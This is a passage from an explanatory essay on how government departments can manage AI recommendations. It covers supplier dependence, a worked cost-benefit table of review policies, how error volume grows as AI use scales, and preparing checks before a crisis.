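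Relying on a single supplier is also risky, because the supplier may raise its prices, withdraw a model or suffer an outage. Having a second supplier makes it possible to leave the first, though it adds little as a check, since AI models share many of their mistakes. Building a tool in-house does not necessarily remove the dependence on suppliers. The British government's own chatbot, Redbox, had more than 6,000 users in summer 2025, but it was partly built on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. By October the government was winding it down, partly because many departments could get Microsoft's Copilot Chat for free. A department could find out how dependent it is by switching off its main AI system for a week each year and noting which work stops.

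### What caution costs

One objection to these rules is that they slow decisions down. Good advice is useless if it arrives too late to use, and a department that checks everything will lose much of the benefit of AI systems. Officials also have little reason to hurry, because the press will blame them for a bad decision but rarely notices when they fail to make a good one.

Suppose a department gets 100 AI recommendations a year, of which 90% are right. Eighty concern small decisions, where a right recommendation gains 1 and a wrong one loses 2. Twenty concern large decisions, where a right recommendation gains 5 and a wrong one loses 50. Review catches 60% of errors, but the delay removes 20% of the benefit.

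| Policy | Small decisions | Large decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 56 | −10 | 46 |
| Review everything | 51 | 32 | 83 |
| Review only the large decisions | 56 | 32 | 88 |

The objection is right that review does more harm than good for the small decisions, but acting without review on the large ones would lose money on average. These numbers are invented, but they show why the FDA, the Aqua Book and the bank regulators all match the amount of checking to what is at stake. This requires somebody to recognise a large decision in advance, which is difficult. A choice about how to count untraced infections may look like a technical detail but determine whether the government buys filters for every school.

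Better AI does not automatically remove the need for checks. Naito points out that the number of serious failures is what matters in high-stakes fields, and that this number rises if the volume of work grows faster than the error rate falls. A system that is wrong half as often but makes three times as many decisions produces 50% more failures. But people make mistakes too, so total failures may still fall if the system replaces decisions that people would have made worse. A department can only find out by counting both the system's failures and people's.

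Some decisions cannot wait for review. The bank regulators' guidance allows a bank to use a model before anyone has validated it when the need is urgent, but the bank should then tell the people affected about the model's limitations, restrict its use or monitor it more closely.

The minister could have done much of the work before the virus appeared. Her department could have tested its AI system on old outbreaks, agreed on how to count infections, drawn up the plan for a school lottery and negotiated a contract that lets it return filters that don't work. When the outbreak began, her officials would have needed days to check the new parts of the analysis, instead of months to check all of it.
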